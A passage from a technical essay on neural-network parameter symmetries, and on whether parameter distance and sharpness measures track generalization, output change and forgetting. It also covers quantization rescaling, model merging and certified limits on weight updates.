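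*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends these laws to attention. For a head without RoPE, gradient flow conserves every entry of QᵀQ − KᵀK and of the corresponding difference for the value and output matrices. When d = 128, the query–key difference contains 8,256 independent numbers, but the query and key weights can change in 16,384 independent directions without changing what the head computes. The other 8,128 directions are rotations, which have no conserved quantity. Each step is still perpendicular to them, but many steps along a curved path can add up to a rotation. This can't unbalance the sizes of the query and key weights, because rotations preserve their norms. With RoPE, the same argument gives one conserved difference of squared norms for each plane. In a gated feed-forward block, it gives a conserved difference between the squared norms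 of each channel's up and down weights. Skip connections don't affect the laws within a block. The proofs leave out normalization layers, and it is not known whether parallel heads have further laws.

### What breaks the law

Real training takes steps of a finite size η. If g_w and g_a are the gradients for a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, one step of gradient descent changes its imbalance by exactly

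η²(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_a‖²),

because the terms proportional to η cancel. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, writes the total drift between layers in the same form, as η² times a sum of gradient imbalances. Training on random batches of data doesn't add a term proportional to η. Each batch has its own loss with the same symmetry, so gradient noise breaks the law only in combination with finite steps.

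Marcotte and colleagues prove that the expected drift is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves this bound. They confirmed the dependence on the squared step size in a ResNet-18 and in the first attention head of a transformer that classified film reviews. But the ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps, so they provide little evidence about the total drift over a full training run. The theorem also assumes bounded gradients, which may not hold for deep networks.

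Finite steps often make weights more balanced. In the toy network, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², so the imbalance shrinks unless the step is very large. The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites experiments in which imbalance decayed exponentially at large learning rates, and a theoretical analysis in which gradient noise also favored balanced solutions.

Large steps also make gradient descent unlikely to end at the most lopsided copies, because of the same extreme sharpness that makes those copies troublesome. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, where η is the step size. Near this limit, called the edge of stability, the weights oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) models the average path of these oscillations. In the toy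 network, the oscillations always push the weights toward balance, but they can stop before the weights are balanced. At a minimum with uv = 1, the largest eigenvalue is u² + v². With η = 0.01 it can be at most 200, so u can't exceed about 14.1. Settling at (100, 0.01) would require a step size of 0.0002 or less.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, reduces the imbalance more directly. If it shrinks the weights at rate λ, it shrinks both squared norms, and therefore their difference, at rate 2λ. Under gradient flow, the imbalance after time t is then e^(−2λt) times its initial value. If each step removes 0.01 percent of every weight, the imbalance halves about every 3,500 steps.

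Adam is the most serious problem for the conservation law, because developers train most language models with it or its variants. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so the update is no longer perpendicular to the orbit. In a simplified version, every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Starting from (2, 0.1), u and v then reach about (2.33, 0.43), and the imbalance grows from 3.99 to about 5.2 instead of staying constant. For larger linear and attention layers, Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conserved quantities under this simplified Adam and found none.

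Without a conservation law, the result of training with Adam depends on which equivalent copy of the network it starts from, though this does not mean that Adam produces extreme rescalings. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* compared equivalent transformers that differed only by a rotation of each head's queries and keys. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of control pairs that began with random changes of about one ten-millionth. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls. LoRA adapters behaved the same way, although the adapted models' losses stayed close.

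Some training methods deliberately move weights along an orbit. Zhao and colleagues' survey describes methods that rescale neurons between training steps to minimize the weight norm, which balances each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023) analyzes teleportation, which instead looks for an equivalent setting with a larger gradient to speed up training. In the toy network the gradient has length |uv − 1|·√(u² + v²), so an unrestricted search would make the weights ever more lopsided. The paper's theory assumes that the gradient length has a maximum, as it does when the search covers only a bounded set of transformations.

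None of these experiments measures the imbalance of a large language model after full training with Adam and weight decay. The nearest evidence comes from a small transformer that Guerrero trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay on its queries and keys. By epoch 12,000, an entry of QᵀQ differed by 18 from the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, so at least one column of Q had a squared length of 18 or more. This single run shows that the queries grew, but not whether the keys grew with them. Anyone with access to a model's weights can easily measure its imbalance by comparing the query and key norms in each RoPE plane, and the up and down norms of each feed-forward channel.

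### Weights that feed a normalization layer

Batch normalization cancels the scale of a neuron's incoming weights w, so the orbit is the ray from zero through w. The gradient g is perpendicular to this ray, and by Pythagoras's theorem a step of gradient descent gives

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without weight decay, the length of w can therefore only grow. Only the direction of w affects the output, and the same step turns a longer vector less. A sideways step of length 0.1 turns w by 5.7 degrees when w has length 1, but by only 0.48 degrees when it has length 12.

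The gradient also becomes smaller as w grows, because doubling w halves the effect of a given change to it. If ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖ for a constant G, then after k steps ‖w‖⁴ is approximately its initial value plus 2η²G²k. With η = 0.1, G = 1 and an initial length of 1, the length reaches about 12 after a million steps. Weight decay eventually stops this growth, at the length where it removes as much from the squared length as each gradient step adds.

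*Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives exact equations for quantities like these, and the equations account for weight decay, momentum, noise and finite steps. They cover 12,751 combinations of parameters in one image classifier with batch normalization.

This kind of rescaling happens in ordinary training, so the same parameter distance can correspond to different changes in behavior even when nobody converts the model. If w grows from length 1 to length 12 and ends up pointing in its original direction, it has moved a distance of 11 without changing the function. Some transformers normalize each query and key vector, so the overall scale of each head's query and key matrices also has no effect, except through the small constant in the divisor.

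### Rescaling before quantization

Developers often quantize a model before deployment, which means storing its weights as small integers multiplied by a shared scale. With 8 bits, the integers typically run from −127 to 127, and the largest weight in a matrix determines the scale. A few large weights can therefore leave the small ones with very little precision. In 2019, Markus Nagel and colleagues showed how to avoid this in ReLU networks by rescaling neurons before rounding. If a neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights have absolute values r₁ and r₂, the method multiplies its incoming weights by √(r₂/r₁) and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. Both maxima become √(r₁r₂), and the rescaling doesn't change the network's outputs.

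Suppose a network f has two hidden ReLU neurons. The first has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has an incoming weight of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 100. Each neuron contributes max(0, x) to the output, so f(1) = 2. The two incoming weights share one 8-bit quantization scale, and the two outgoing weights share another.

| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Distance from original | f(1) |
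|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (0.01, 100) | 0 | 2 |
| Rounded | (1, 0.787) | (0.00787, 100) | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| Rescaled | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 99 | 2 |
| Rescaled, then rounded | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 99 | 2 |

Rounding the weights directly moves them by 0.21 and reduces the output by 21 percent. Rescaling the weights before rounding moves them by 99 but avoids the error entirely. Someone who screened models with a limit on parameter distance would therefore reject the accurate model while accepting the damaged one.

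In large language models, a few coordinates of the token vectors are often far larger than the rest, which makes the vectors hard to quantize. The SmoothQuant method divides each coordinate by a factor and multiplies the weights applied to it by the same factor. It builds the division into the gains of the preceding normalization layer, so the model needs no extra computation. If a coordinate reaches 64 and the weights applied to it reach 0.25, a factor of 16 brings both maxima to 4. Those weights are now 16 times as large, but their product with the token vectors is unchanged.

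QuaRot and SpinQuant spread out large coordinates by rotating the residual stream. QuaRot uses random rotations of a special form, while SpinQuant learns rotations that suit the quantized model. Both first fold the normalization gains into the neighboring matrices. The rotation preserves each matrix's norm, but it mixes the entries so thoroughly that the distance between the original and rotated matrices is typically about 1.4 times that norm. Before rounding, the rotated network gives the same outputs as the original except for tiny numerical errors.

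Folding by itself can also change weights a lot. When a model with batch normalization is in use, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so normalization only multiplies each neuron's input by one constant and adds another. Deployment software commonly folds both constants into the preceding layer. If a neuron's gain is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.1, its incoming weights become ten times as large. The software then removes the normalization layer, so the original and folded models don't have the same list of parameters.

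### Merging and further training

Merging two models usually means averaging their weights. Before averaging, developers may reorder one model's neurons to match the other's, which changes the positions of its weights but not its outputs or weight norm. The merged model computes a new function, which depends on which of each model's equivalent sets of weights was used. For example, the LoRA factors (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same update BA, but averaging the factors gives zero. Averaging the two products gives the correct update, BA.

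*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* measures how much merging rotated copies of a transformer raises the loss. Merging two copies trained from scratch on text with Adam raised it by 0.052 nats, even after a further rotation to align them. The increase was essentially zero for copies trained with gradient descent. It was also zero for copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained GPT-2 model, which is closer to how developers usually merge models.

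Training after a conversion can turn a harmless rescaling into a difference in behavior. Suppose the toy network's target rises from 1 to 1.1 and it takes one gradient step with η = 0.01. From (1, 1), its output rises to 1.002. From (100, 0.01), its output rises to 11, and the next step makes it far worse. The two copies gave the same outputs before the update, so testing the converted model then would not have revealed the problem.

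### One training run compared with a deployment history

For a single training run, the evidence mostly supports using parameter distance on one fixed model. Plain gradient descent nearly preserves the initial balance, and large steps and weight decay tend to improve it. The main exception is that weights feeding a normalization layer grow. The guarantee is weaker for Adam, and without measurements on large models, moderate rescalings can't be ruled out. However, none of this evidence suggests that ordinary training produces copies as extreme as (100, 0.01).

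The evidence favors the critics when the whole deployment history is considered. Quantization routinely involves large changes to the weights that preserve the network's function. A distance that is invariant only when both networks are transformed in the same way won't always cancel these changes. The rescaling factors depend on the weights and sometimes on sample data, so an updated model gets slightly different factors from the reference model, and a random rotation may differ each time the tool runs. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing the two versions before conversion and then checking the converted model's outputs separately. Outsiders who receive only the deployed files can't compare the versions before conversion, so a large parameter distance they measure may reflect only a change in the conversion software.

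## How well each measure tracks generalization and output change

Conversion tools rescale real networks often enough that a measure sensitive to rescaling can mislead. But a measure unaffected by rescaling may still track behavior poorly. To test a measure, researchers train many networks, compute the measure for each one, and check how closely it follows a property they care about, such as generalization or output change.

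Studies have tested these measures against two targets that are easy to confuse, generalization and output change. Generalization is how well a single network performs on new data, while output change is how much an updated network's outputs differ from the reference model's. Two classifiers that each get 5 percent of test images wrong generalize equally well, but they can disagree on up to 10 percent of the images. Most of the research is about sharpness and generalization, but anyone monitoring a model that keeps learning needs to know about output change.

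### Adaptive sharpness in small image classifiers

Kwon and colleagues expected adaptive sharpness to track generalization more closely than ordinary sharpness does. They trained the image classifier WideResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, using 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). They kept the networks with training accuracy above 99 percent and compared each one's sharpness with its generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the training loss.

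The statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger generalization gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller one. A τ of 1 means that flatter networks always generalize better, −1 means that sharper ones always do, and 0 means no relationship. The first row of the table covers all the networks. Each of the other rows gives the average τ when one training setting varies and the rest are held fixed.

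| Setting varied | Ordinary, Euclidean norm | Adaptive, Euclidean norm | Ordinary, maximum norm | Adaptive, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |

With the Euclidean norm, ordinary sharpness puts about 59 percent of pairs in the right order and adaptive sharpness about 82 percent. This is the best evidence that correcting for scale makes a measure more informative, but nearly all of the improvement in the one-setting rows comes from weight decay. Over the other three settings, τ averages 0.44 for ordinary and 0.39 for adaptive sharpness with the Euclidean norm, and 0.58 and 0.62 with the maximum norm. For dropout, the correction reverses the sign of τ with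 the Euclidean norm but not with the maximum norm.

This pattern probably arises because weight decay acts more directly on the size of the weights than any other setting. Most weights in a WideResNet feed a batch normalization layer, so shrinking them barely affects the network's outputs. But a step of fixed length becomes larger relative to the weights, so ordinary sharpness rises. If stronger weight decay also improves generalization, ordinary sharpness ranks the networks in the wrong order. Adaptive sharpness avoids this error because the region it searches shrinks with the weights.

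Kwon and colleagues also chose each measure's radius to maximize its correlation with the generalization gap in these same networks. The comparison is fair because they did this for both ordinary and adaptive sharpness, but both correlations are probably higher than they would be on new networks with the radius fixed in advance.

### Transformers and larger datasets

The most extensive test of adaptive sharpness came two years later, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023). They tested whether sharpness correlates strongly with test error, or whether the flattest networks at least generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. They focused on worst-case adaptive sharpness with the maximum norm. Using the generalization gap instead of test error gave similar results.

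They also accounted for the scale of a classifier's scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number greater than 1 changes the function by making the classifier more confident, but the error rate stays the same because the classifier still picks the same classes. If it already gets every training example right, its loss and adaptive sharpness both approach zero as the multiplier grows. They therefore computed sharpness both from the raw scores and after dividing each input's scores by their standard deviation. The table gives the range of τ over the radii they tried.

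| Networks | Raw scores | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| Vision transformers pretrained on a larger image set | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.49 to −0.45 |
| 72 versions of the image model CLIP, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| 50 fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
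| ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.30 |

The correlations are mostly weak, and the strongest ones are negative, so sharper networks had lower test error. The networks' errors varied enough for a useful measure to correlate clearly with them. Test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent among the 56 vision transformers. The BERT models differed only in their random seed and did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their error on one set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 45 to 95 percent. Sharpness correlated only weakly with that error too, with a τ of −0.24 to −0.09.

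One version of the measure did better in one setting, the 56 vision transformers, where τ was 0.42 to 0.46. This version normalizes the scores and averages the rise in loss over random perturbations instead of taking the worst case. Its τ was −0.25 to −0.11 for the transformers pretrained on more images and −0.37 to 0.01 for BERT, so it would be hard to know in advance when to rely on it.

In the CLIP results, the correlation between sharpness and error depends heavily on the test data. At one radius, the raw-score measure has a τ of 0.20 with error on ImageNet and −0.58 with error on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, even though the networks and their sharpness values are the same in both comparisons. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the difference. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks, but they also altered more of the features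 that CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset, and those features help with unfamiliar images.

Their results on CIFAR-10 conflict most directly with the earlier ones, since both teams used convolutional networks on the same dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 classifiers and kept those with a training error of at most 1 percent. With the maximum norm, ordinary sharpness had a τ of 0.29 to 0.30, better than adaptive sharpness at every radius on raw scores. With the Euclidean norm, τ for worst-case sharpness was 0.17 to 0.25 in the ordinary version and −0.42 to −0.17 in the adaptive version. Correcting for scale therefore made the measure less informative here.

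The choice of training settings may explain much of the disagreement. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimization, and two ways of altering the training images, but not weight decay, which accounted for most of the improvement Kwon and colleagues found. Among ResNets trained with the same image alterations, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but the correlation did not hold across groups. The sign of the correlation can also depend on the radius used to measure sharpness. For the ResNets, worst-case adaptive sharpness on raw scores has a τ of −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 and 0.26 at 0.008.

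### Correcting for attention

Da Silva and colleagues argue that sharpness had seemed uninformative in transformers because adaptive sharpness does not correct for the matrix symmetries of attention. They compared adaptive sharpness with geodesic sharpness, using both the ratio and product metrics.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, ratio metric | Geodesic, product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
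| Diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| Language models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly with generalization in every row. The improvement is large for the vision transformers. For the language models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, τ is still only 0.38, so the measure puts only 69 percent of pairs in the same order as generalization.

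The relationship between sharpness and generalization has opposite signs in the two kinds of transformer. Da Silva and colleagues define generalization as the gap between training and test performance, so the negative values for ImageNet would mean that sharper vision transformers generalized better, whereas among language models the flatter ones did. The two kinds would still differ if the sign convention were reversed. To use sharpness on a new kind of model, someone would first have to find out the direction of the relationship from other models of that kind.

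Two results also suggest that uncorrected attention symmetries are not the whole explanation. Adaptive sharpness performed poorly for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, which have no attention. Geodesic sharpness also did better than adaptive sharpness in diagonal linear networks, which multiply pairs of weights and add up the results. The only continuous symmetry of these networks is the rescaling of each pair, and adaptive sharpness is invariant to that. The improvement must therefore come from something else, such as the curved steps or the choice of metric. The same could be true of part of the improvement in transformers.

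### What removing the effect of scale can achieve

A measure of a network's function must be invariant, meaning that it gives the same value to any two copies with the same outputs. Otherwise, its correlation with behavior depends on which copies the researcher has. If each network in Kwon and colleagues' study were rescaled by a different random factor without changing its outputs, adaptive sharpness would keep its τ of 0.636 (ignoring the small constant used for stability), but ordinary sharpness could rank the networks in almost any order.

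Invariance only determines what a measure ignores. A measure that gives every network a score of 7 is invariant but contains no information. A useful measure must also respond to the right features of the function a network computes.

A calculation shows how much invariance can help. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the function and one that depends only on the scale of the weights. The function part has an ordinary correlation of 0.6 with the generalization gap. The scale part varies just as much but is uncorrelated with both the gap and the function part. The whole score then has a correlation of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, with the gap, and removing the scale part raises this to 0.6. If the function part has no correlation with the gap, removing the scale part leaves the correlation at zero. If all the networks have similar scales, removing it barely changes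 the correlation.

The scale part can also be related to generalization, because training settings such as weight decay and the learning rate affect both. Removing scale improves the prediction a great deal when scale pushes the score in the wrong direction, as it seems to have done with weight decay, but makes the prediction worse when scale pushes the score in the right direction.

Even two invariant measures can rank networks in opposite orders, as happens with diagonal linear networks. Such a network has weights uᵢ and vᵢ for each input xᵢ and computes the sum of βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the βᵢ, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest absolute value. If one network has β = (2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and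 another has β = (1, 1, 1, 1), the first is flatter on average because its sum is 2.3 rather than 4, but the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest value is 1 rather than 2.

Which ranking predicts generalization depends on the data. A small sum predicts good generalization when only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is a better predictor when all inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, 90 percent of them irrelevant. The average-case measure had a τ of around 0.8 with test loss, but they could choose that measure only because they knew how the data was generated. For photographs or text, nobody knows which property of the function corresponds to that sum.

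### Parameter distance during training

Output change is a more direct test of parameter distance, because both compare the same two networks. While training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Benjamin and colleagues measured how far the weights moved and how much the output probabilities changed on a fixed batch of images. They measured both between successive updates, between successive epochs (passes through the training data), and from the start of training.

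Early in training, a given change in the weights came with a large change in the outputs. The ratio of function distance to parameter distance then fell and settled at a roughly constant value once test error stopped improving, around epoch 60. This happened at all three time scales. A limit on parameter distance tuned at the end of training would have allowed much larger output changes near the beginning.

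Between successive epochs, weight distance and function distance were negatively correlated for most of training, so the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. Opposite trends in the two distances over a training run can produce a negative correlation by themselves, so this result doesn't show that a longer step from the same weights has less effect. Still, a graph of weight movement per epoch would have given the wrong impression of when the network's behavior was changing most. Distance from the starting weights was a better guide, with a clear positive relationship to function distance, though the slope changed as training went on. Between single updates, the two distances were correlated late in training but less so early on.

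Growing weights could explain part of the falling ratio, since the network used batch normalization and a given step turns a longer weight vector less. They can't be the only cause, because the ratio also changed in networks without batch normalization. The ratio may also fall because the outputs are probabilities, which approach 0 and 1 as a classifier becomes confident and then respond less to a given change in its scores. Weight decay also strongly affected the ratio, mainly by reducing how far the weights moved late in training.

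The ratio settles by the end of training, which supports using parameter distance for one fixed model. Once the ratio is measured, the length of a further update of the same kind gives a reasonable idea of how much the outputs will change. The experiment doesn't show that this works for other kinds of updates, such as training on a new task. Benjamin and colleagues also tested only Euclidean distance, so their results don't show whether a relative or otherwise invariant distance would have had a steadier ratio.

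Their experiment also shows that a network's outputs can keep changing considerably after its test error has leveled off. In a related experiment, they trained three copies of the network from different random weights on 5,000 images. The copies' weights started far apart, but their functions were nearly the same. At first the functions changed in nearly the same way, while the weights moved even further apart. Later the functions diverged too, although all three copies ended with a test accuracy of about 50 percent.

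### Predicting what a model forgets

Forgetting is a consequence of output change that developers particularly want to avoid. In the digits-and-clothing experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting far better than weight change did. The new task was only to tell even digits from odd, so any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They trained about 500 versions of the network with reinforcement learning and about 500 with supervised fine-tuning (training on fixed example answers), using a range of learning rates. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained in a quadratic fit.

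| Quantity | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the digits | 96% |
| KL(new‖old) on the digits | 93% |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 80% |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 56% |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 58% |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 34% |
| Change in hidden activations | 52% to 55% |

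Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, even though small ones sometimes caused a lot. Invariance under rescaling made no visible difference among the measures of weight change. The Fisher-weighted measure is jointly invariant, but it explained no more than the spectral norm, which rescaling can change. This is expected because every run started from the same pretrained network, so the starting weights had the same scales and there was little for invariance to correct. The Fisher-weighted measure might still do better in a comparison across networks with different scales.

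More surprisingly, the Euclidean distance between output probabilities did no better than the best measures of weight change, probably because this distance has an upper limit. The original network had learned to give each of the five even labels a probability of about 0.2 for an even digit. Suppose one update raises a single label to 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other four, and another raises it to 0.9999. The Euclidean distances from the original probabilities are almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. KL(old‖new) is 3.2 for the first update and 6.9 for the second, because it keeps rising as the other labels approach zero. Both measures depend only on the network's outputs, so they differ only in which output changes they emphasize.

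A further experiment suggests that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is more than a coincidence. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest in KL divergence to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on labels drawn from these distributions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that counting how many weights have changed can be misleading. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a language model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the bfloat16 number format, in which very small updates round to no change. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same, but all of the weights changed.

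For language models, the evidence is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues' figure of 71 percent comes from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same link in two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on three other tasks. One group of models learned from fixed example answers, a second from the original model's own correct answers, and a third through reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the drop in performance on other tasks, in percent, followed by KL(old‖new).

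| Model and new task | Example answers | Own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 26.2; 61.1 | 6.9; 52.4 | 1.6; 2.6 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 28.9; 48.4 | 34.6; 39.3 | 0.3; 4.1 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 24.2; 1,254.7 | 25.3; 796.7 | −0.6; 70.6 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 6.2; 47.8 | 3.0; 25.0 | 0.6; 1.5 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 11.9; 9.2 | 14.0; 3.0 | 0.5; 0.4 |
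| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 29.5; 846.6 | 19.5; 896.1 | 0.9; 34.9 |

Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six rows, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the model with the smaller divergence forgot more in four of the six rows. The linear correlation between divergence and forgetting across all 18 results is 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. Some of the scatter may be sampling error, since each divergence comes from only 100 examples.

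KL divergence values are also hard to compare across tasks. Qwen lost 14 percent on other tasks after a divergence of 3.0 on general knowledge, while Llama lost nothing after a divergence of 70.6 on arithmetic puzzles. A single KL limit between those two values would have blocked the harmless update and allowed the damaging one. Neither study reports how well weight change predicts forgetting in its language models. The only direct comparison between weight change and KL divergence was made on the small digit network.

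## What a limit on parameter distance can certify

Suppose a developer lets a deployed model keep learning on condition that its weights θ′ stay within a distance r of the reference model θ:

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ r.

Software can easily enforce this rule by measuring the distance after every update and undoing any step that goes too far. But the rule concerns weights, and the people who rely on the model want a guarantee about its behavior. If X is a set of inputs and τ is the largest output change they will accept, the guarantee they want is

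for every θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ r and every x in X, |f(θ′, x) − f(θ, x)| ≤ τ.

A guarantee based on parameter distance would cover every version of the model within the limit, including versions that don't exist yet, so the developer wouldn't have to test each update. It would also cover every input, including those nobody has tried. Testing can't provide either kind of coverage, because it examines only particular versions on particular inputs.

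### What a bare limit leaves out

A limit on parameter distance doesn't determine which updates are allowed unless the developer specifies a norm. For example, an update that changes each of a million weights by 0.001 has size 0.001 if measured by the largest single change, 1 by the Euclidean norm, and 1,000 by the sum of the absolute changes. A limit of 0.1 allows the update under the first norm and forbids it under the other two.

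The developer also has to say which copy of the network to measure from. Suppose each weight of the toy network f(x) = v·max(0, ux) can change by up to 0.1. If the weights start at (u, v) = (1, 1), f(1) stays between 0.81 and 1.21. But f(1) can range from about −9 to 11 if they start at (100, 0.01), which computes the same function.

To limit how much outputs can change, a limit r on parameter distance needs a Lipschitz constant K that holds everywhere in the allowed region. The limit then certifies a tolerance of τ = K·r. For the input x = 1 and r = 0.1, the smallest valid K is 2.1 around the weights (1, 1) and about 100 around (100, 0.01). If the input set X includes inputs up to 10, both constants are ten times as large. Without K and X, a limit of 0.1 is compatible with any change in behavior.

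The right tolerance depends on how people use the output. If a credit model approves scores above zero, an output change of up to 0.1 can reverse the decision only for applicants whose scores are within 0.1 of zero. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore guarantee that the expected value of a chosen measure of failure, such as the error rate on an earlier task, stays at or below a set level, whatever data the update procedure receives. They point out that the reference model must itself meet this requirement, since the procedure might receive no data. A procedure that never changes the model also meets it, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the model can learn anything useful.

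A limit on distance alone can accept harmful updates and reject harmless ones. If the developer stores the toy network as (100, 0.01) and sets a limit of 0.1, an update to (100, 0.11) passes although it raises f(1) from 1 to 11, and a conversion to (200, 0.005) fails although every output stays the same. With a verified constant, the developer can choose r small enough to exclude the harmful updates, but a smaller r also excludes more of the harmless ones. Rejecting a harmless update is usually better than accepting a harmful one, but it can leave a security flaw unfixed.

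### Limits per update and limits from the reference model

Limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total distance the weights can move. A hundred updates of length 0.01 can move the weights a distance of 1 if they all point the same way, or typically about 0.1 if their directions are random and independent.

Behavior can change faster than these distances suggest. Around (1, 1), changing each weight by at most 0.048 keeps f(1) within 0.1 of its original value. Ten updates that each raise both weights by 0.048 move them to (1.48, 1.48), where f(1) is 2.19. The output has changed by 1.19, more than ten times the tolerance for one update, because each step has more effect as the weights grow. Recomputing the limit before every update would keep each change within 0.1, but the total change could still exceed 0.1.

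Measuring from the reference model prevents this accumulation. For example, SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, returns the weights to the certified box around the original policy after every training step, so every intermediate version has the certified property. This matters for a model that acts while it learns.

Anisimov and colleagues trained an agent to cross a frozen lake on a small grid without falling into holes, then used three methods to train it further on a lake with the holes in different places. All three resulting agents crossed the new lake perfectly. On the original lake, an average of 10 percent of routes were safe after ordinary training, 60 percent with the soft penalty of elastic weight consolidation, and 100 percent with SafeAdapt's hard limits.

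The certificate covered safety on the original task but not competence. In a second test, an agent collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. After training on a new layout with its parameters kept within the limits, the agent still avoided every poisoned apple on the original layout. But its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary training.

A cumulative limit can also stop a model from learning. Anisimov and colleagues note that the certified region may contain no good policy for the new task. On their largest lake, the agent under the limit did slightly worse on the new task than the other agents. A developer could review the model and start measuring distance from the new version, but each reset allows the weights to move further from the original.

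To preserve a model's performance on several earlier tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region for each task and keep the weights inside every region. The overlap can only shrink as tasks are added. If some data from the earlier tasks is still available, they can instead compute one region for all the tasks.

### Advice that should survive an update

Researchers have built and tested guarantees of this kind for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision from a model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a £10,000 loan to someone who earns £50,000, with the explanation that an income of £55,000 would have been enough. The applicant may need a year to reach that income, and if the lender retrains the model in the meantime,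 the new model could easily still refuse the loan. This is because the usual methods look for the smallest sufficient change, which puts the applicant just past the boundary between refusal and approval.

According to the survey, Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues introduced the assumption in 2021 that an update changes the parameters by at most a small constant. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) check advice against every model that this assumption allows. In one of their examples, a model scores applicants by −x₁ + x₂ and approves those who score zero or more. It refuses an applicant at (0.7, 0.5) but would approve the same applicant at (0.7, 0.7), where the score is exactly zero.

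If both weights can change by up to 0.1, the score at (0.7, 0.7) can fall between −0.14 and 0.14, so the advice may fail. At (0.7, 0.86) the score lies between 0.004 and 0.316, so every allowed model approves. The strict version of their definition also requires every allowed model to refuse the original applicant, since otherwise an update could make the advice unnecessary. The original applicant's score stays between −0.32 and −0.08, so the advice meets this requirement too.

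For ReLU networks, Jiang and colleagues use a solver that treats each neuron's on–off state as a yes-or-no choice and computes a lower limit on the score over all allowed weights. If this limit is at least zero, the advice is valid for every model in the box. This is a complete behavioral guarantee for a single input, since it specifies the weights, the norm, the input and the tolerance, which is that the score must not fall below zero. The solver bounds the output directly, so no separate constant K is needed. But the guarantee gives no reason to expect the lender's next model to lie inside the box.

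### Assumptions about outputs instead of weights

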